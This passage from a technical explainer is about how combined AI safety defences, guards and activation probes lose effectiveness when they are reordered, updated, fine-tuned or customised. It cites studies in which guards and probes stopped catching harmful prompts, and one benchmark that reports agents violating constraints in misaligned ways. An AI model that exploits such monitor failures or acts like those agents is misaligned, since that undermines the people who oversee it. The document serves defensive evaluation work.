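The regression rate can also understate a large increase in risk. After CAT, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to only 0.6% of the prompts, and the task vector raised this to 28.7%, a regression rate of 0.417. Unbias after DPO on Gemma 2 2B had a higher rate, 0.798, although the risk rose less, from 40.5% to 53.6%. A contract should therefore limit the risk itself as well as the share of protection lost.

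### Comparing the finished models

Reversing the order of two defences often changed the regression rate. On Llama 3.2 1B, applying RMU after DPO undid 31% of DPO's safety gain, while applying DPO after RMU lowered privacy risk further. These two rates describe different risks, because the rate always measures the risk that the first defence targeted. The finished models' scores are more useful for choosing an order.

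| Model | Order | Regression rate | Final safety risk | Final risk for the other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO, then RMU | 0.310 | 0.525 | Privacy 0.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RMU, then DPO | −0.058 | 0.555 | Privacy 0.036 |
| Gemma 2 2B | DPO, then NPO | 0.697 | 0.519 | Privacy 0.051 |
| Gemma 2 2B | NPO, then DPO | 0.000 | 0.608 | Privacy 0.031 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Unbias, then CAT | 0.600 | 0.323 | Fairness 0.232 |
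| Llama 3.2 1B | CAT, then Unbias | −0.120 | 0.253 | Fairness 0.036 |

For DPO combined with RMU or NPO, the order without a conflict produced the model with the higher safety risk. On Gemma 2 2B, NPO raised safety risk from the undefended model's 0.569 to 0.808, and DPO then lowered it only to 0.608. The regression rate doesn't capture this because it counts only damage to a protection already in place.

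The order in which CAT and Unbias are trained matters a lot. Training CAT first gave lower final safety and fairness risks on four of the six models. On the other two, it gave much lower fairness risk, with safety risk at most 3 percentage points higher.

### Do the defences undo each other's changes?

Meng and colleagues suggest that a second defence sometimes pushes the model's activations back towards where they were before the first defence. They examined this in 11 selected sequences.

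For safety, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction in activation space. They kept a direction only if pushing the activations along it made the model more likely to comply. Then, in the defended model, they restored the activations along that direction to their values before the defence and left the rest unchanged. If the model became more likely to comply again, the defence depended partly on changing the activations along that direction. They used similar tests for privacy and fairness, and measured risk from the probabilities of certain words instead of generating full answers.

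In all eight sequences where the first defence's protection weakened, the second defence moved the activations in the opposite direction from the first. In the three where the protection held or improved, it moved them in the same direction.

The directions match well, but the size of the reversal doesn't track the size of the loss. On a scale where −1 would roughly cancel the first defence's change, the sequence with the largest loss, 70% of DPO's gain, had a reversal of only −0.05. Another sequence had a reversal of −1.3 and lost less than 5%. The restoring test shows that the first defence depended on these changes, but not that reversing them caused the loss.

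An experiment with a training penalty provides more direct evidence. In six of the conflicts, the researchers repeated the second defence's training with a penalty for moving activations against the first defence's change. The regression rates had ranged from 0.045 to 0.697, and all six fell to zero or below. The second defence kept at least 96.9% of its own gain. These results are promising, but they may overstate the penalty's benefit because it used examples from the same benchmarks that supplied the risk scores. The researchers also compared the penalty only with training without one, and mixing some of the first defence's training data into the second round might work just as well.

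### One defence can raise other risks

A single defence can also cause this damage. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, an overlapping team (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) applied one defence at a time and measured its effect on risks it didn't target. They used nine measures, including compliance with harmful requests, needless refusals, agreement with stereotypes and leaks of email addresses. They tested 18 defended models they had trained themselves and 14 that other researchers had published.

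Excluding small changes in risks that started near zero left 166 comparisons. An untargeted risk changed significantly in 128 of them (77.1%), increasing in 83 and decreasing in 45. However, the five runs behind each comparison differed only in the randomness of the model's answers, so the significance test doesn't account for chance differences between training runs or sets of prompts. Some relative changes of under 2% also counted as significant.

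Any fine-tuning might have such side effects, so for four of the increases, the researchers also trained models on school maths problems with similar settings as a comparison. NPO raised compliance with harmful requests by 35.2% on Llama 3.2 1B, while maths training lowered it by 5.8%. In two of the four cases, maths training raised the risk too, but only by about a third as much as the defence.

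The choice of test can hide a side effect. A safety-trained version of Mistral refused direct requests for private information as often as it had before the training. But when the researchers used prompts designed to extract email addresses, the leak rate was 60% higher.

The team also looked for neurons that push the targeted and untargeted risks in opposite directions. Freezing these neurons during training reduced the side effect in all five cases tried. For example, Llama 3.2 1B didn't refuse 37% of harmful requests before NPO and 50% after it. With 83 of the model's roughly 131,000 neurons frozen during NPO, the share rose only to 42%.

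*One Risk Down, Another Up* and *Defenses at Odds* have four privacy and fairness defences and two models in common, which gives eight combinations to compare. In six, they agree on whether the defence made the model more or less willing to help with harmful requests. They disagree about NPO on both models. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, NPO increased that willingness on Llama 3.2 1B and reduced it on Gemma 2 2B, while in *Defenses at Odds* it did the reverse. The papers used different starting checkpoints, prompts and scoring methods. A team can use published side effects to decide what to test, but it shouldn't assume that its own model will change in the same direction.

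### A contract for a training step

A contract can cover a training step and the model it produces, but it can't separate two protections inside one set of weights. The following example, for a step that removes personal data, uses invented limits.

| Part | Clause |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Training starts from a named checkpoint and uses a fixed method, dataset and settings. |
| Guarantee: target risk | Privacy risk is at most 0.10 afterwards. |
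| Guarantee: other risks | No other listed risk rises by more than 1 percentage point, and each stays within the system's limits. |

The assumption must specify the checkpoint because the effect depends on earlier training. On Llama 3.2 1B, NPO raised safety risk after DPO but lowered it after CAT. The last guarantee is easy to forget because developers mostly test a defence against the risk it targets. That guarantee also needs a cumulative limit, because otherwise ten training steps could each add a percentage point.

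*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a way to predict conflicts between defences without testing them together. The method checks whether a later defence overrides an earlier one's changes or removes something the earlier one relies on. For example, some developers mark a model as theirs by training it to respond to a hidden trigger, and later training against manipulated inputs can weaken that response. The method had a balanced accuracy of 90% on eight known combinations and 86% on 30 new ones, all for image classifiers.

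It would probably do worse on the language models above. One of its rules predicts a conflict whenever two defences work at the same stage and the second changes the whole model. That rule seems to predict a conflict in all 144 sequences, but only 57 showed one. Recording what each defence relies on is still worthwhile, because the team can then see which later changes to worry about.

### Replacing a component

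A guard has its own interface, so its contract is easier to compare with its replacement's. A replacement that performs better on average may still fail on requests that the old guard handled correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these failures *negative flips*.

Suppose the old guard misses 10 of 200 harmful requests, and the target refuses all 10. The new guard misses only 6, but the target answers all 6. If the contract limits the guard's miss rate, the new guard may well satisfy it, even though successful attacks have risen from zero to six. If it does, any system-level bound the team derived from the contracts alone still holds. But if the team relied on having measured that no request got past both components, it has to repeat that measurement.

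In practice, the team can proceed as follows.

1. Compare the assumptions. If the new component assumes more, such as shorter inputs, find something that discharges the extra assumption.
2. Measure the new component's guarantees in the same way as the old one's.
3. If the new contract refines the old one, keep the system guarantees that follow from the contracts alone. Otherwise, treat the guarantees that depended on the old contract as lost until new measurements support them.
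4. In either case, repeat measurements that involved the old component together with others, such as joint miss rates and correlations.
5. Replay the saved prompts and read the negative flips, which may reveal a kind of request that the new component handles badly.

A component can also stop meeting its contract when nobody has changed it. A probe reads the target model's activations, so updating the target can change the probe's error rates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold of such probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the target model. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. In another update, false alarms rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. In 11 of 18 tests, which covered 16 public updates, the false-alarm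 rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

Checking the AUC, the usual accuracy measure, would not have revealed any of this. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006 because the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but the scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to about 1% in the nine tests where Shire and Kim report this repair. The team still needs labelled harmful prompts to measure the new miss rate.

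### What should trigger a recheck

| Change | What it can break | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for the target | Its refusals, the decoder if it uses the same model, and any guard that reads the target's answers or activations | The target alone on every listed risk, then those components and the full pipeline |
| Another guard version | Error rates, and the overlap between the guard's misses and those of other layers | The guard and reguard, joint misses and over-refusal |
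| A changed order | The view that later components receive, or the starting point of a later training step | Every component whose input changed and the full pipeline, or the finished model if the order of training changed |
| A new input channel | The decoder's assumption about legible requests, and the guard's assumption that it sees what the target acts on | Transcriptions, attack success and over-refusal for that channel, plus the old channels if the weights changed |

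Changing a model's weights can make it less safe, whether the change is a new version or fine-tuning on harmless data. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared successive models from nine product families and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five and rose in four, with the largest increases in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9). *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models easier to jailbreak when that data closely resembled the data from their original safety training.

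Compressing a model by quantisation, which stores its weights less precisely, may need a lighter check than fine-tuning. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that a probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases after quantisation and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. But none of the updates that Shire and Kim tested lowered AUC by that much either, so a team should check the threshold after quantisation too.

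Customising a guard creates a new version. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless examples of general instructions. The share of harmful prompts that Granite Guardian refused fell from 85% to zero, and all its outputs became ambiguous. The test was small, with only 20 harmful prompts, and rather harsh, because the training data was unlike a guard's normal task. The researchers also scored the guards by searching their output for refusals, which may not suit every guard, since WildGuard scored only 35% before any fine-tuning. The result is still a good reason to test a customised guard before using it.

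Changing the order of two components can change the result even if the components themselves stay the same. This happened when a marker added by one defence made another delete part of a file's title. If the defences were trained into the model, the team can't reorder them without going back to an earlier checkpoint and training again.

When a model gains a new input channel, a team should report attack success for each channel separately, because an average can hide a problem. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that, between two generations of GPT models, attack success rose by 18% on inputs that combined text and pictures but fell by 4% on text alone. Adding a channel may also affect safety on the existing ones. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2, and suggests that adding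 vision disrupted the earlier safety training. This is only a hypothesis, and Gemma 4, which also accepts pictures, had the lowest attack success of the three.

A team may not know that a change has happened. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) reports that the hosted Gemini models it used changed twice while the evaluation was being designed, and that refusal rates shifted between versions. The newest version was much safer, but a team can't count on an update improving safety. A hosted guard, or the model that grades the team's tests, can change in the same way.

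Regular checks help catch unannounced changes. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says lighter evaluations can be triggered by time, development stage, user access or computing power. Developers then do a fuller assessment if the results call for it, and needn't repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

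A deployed pipeline could use a similar two-stage system. Each week, the team would replay the same 1,000 harmless prompts and a few hundred harmful ones, and log each component's verdict. If a guard that normally flags about 10 of the harmless prompts suddenly flags 150 or none, something has probably changed, and the team can look for the cause before repeating the larger tests. After any major change, the team still needs to attack the full pipeline afresh.
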